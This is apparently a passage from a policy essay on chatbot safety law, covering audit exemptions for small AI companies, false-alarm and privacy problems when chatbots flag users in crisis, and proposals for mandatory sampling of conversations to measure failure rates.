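The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. Character.AI had $5.3 million in revenue in its best month, or less than $64 million a year at that rate. A company of that size would be exempt, even though Character.AI's chatbots did badly in the 2026 crisis tests. A cheaper alternative to audits would be to require small companies to run a shared public test, such as DelusionEval, and publish the results.

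False alarms are a more serious problem for reports about people than for reports about products. If 95% of complaints about a chatbot are mistaken, staff lose some time, but the other 5% may reveal a dangerous fault. If a company calls a parent because of a mistaken flag, it could expose a child's private thoughts or put the child in danger at home. Adam's Law does not require a company to notify a parent when doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

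Privacy also limits what a company can tell the person who reports a problem. A worried sister should be able to warn the company about her brother's chats, but this shouldn't give her access to them, since an abusive former partner could send the same message. The company can investigate and change how the chatbot responds without telling her what it found. Public reports could give totals and describe the failure without quoting anyone.

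A duty to report known harm can discourage companies from looking for it, as the threat of liability can, and this is the hardest objection to answer. SB 243 has a version of this problem, because companies that get better at detecting users in crisis will report higher counts.

Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by requiring companies to look for failures. For example, they could require a company to grade a random sample of conversations every month and report the failure rate, the sample size and the grader's error rates. A company that found no failures would then have to show how thoroughly it had looked. This would work best for failures that are common enough to appear in a sample and that graders already know how to recognize. Companies would still need outside reports to learn about other failures.
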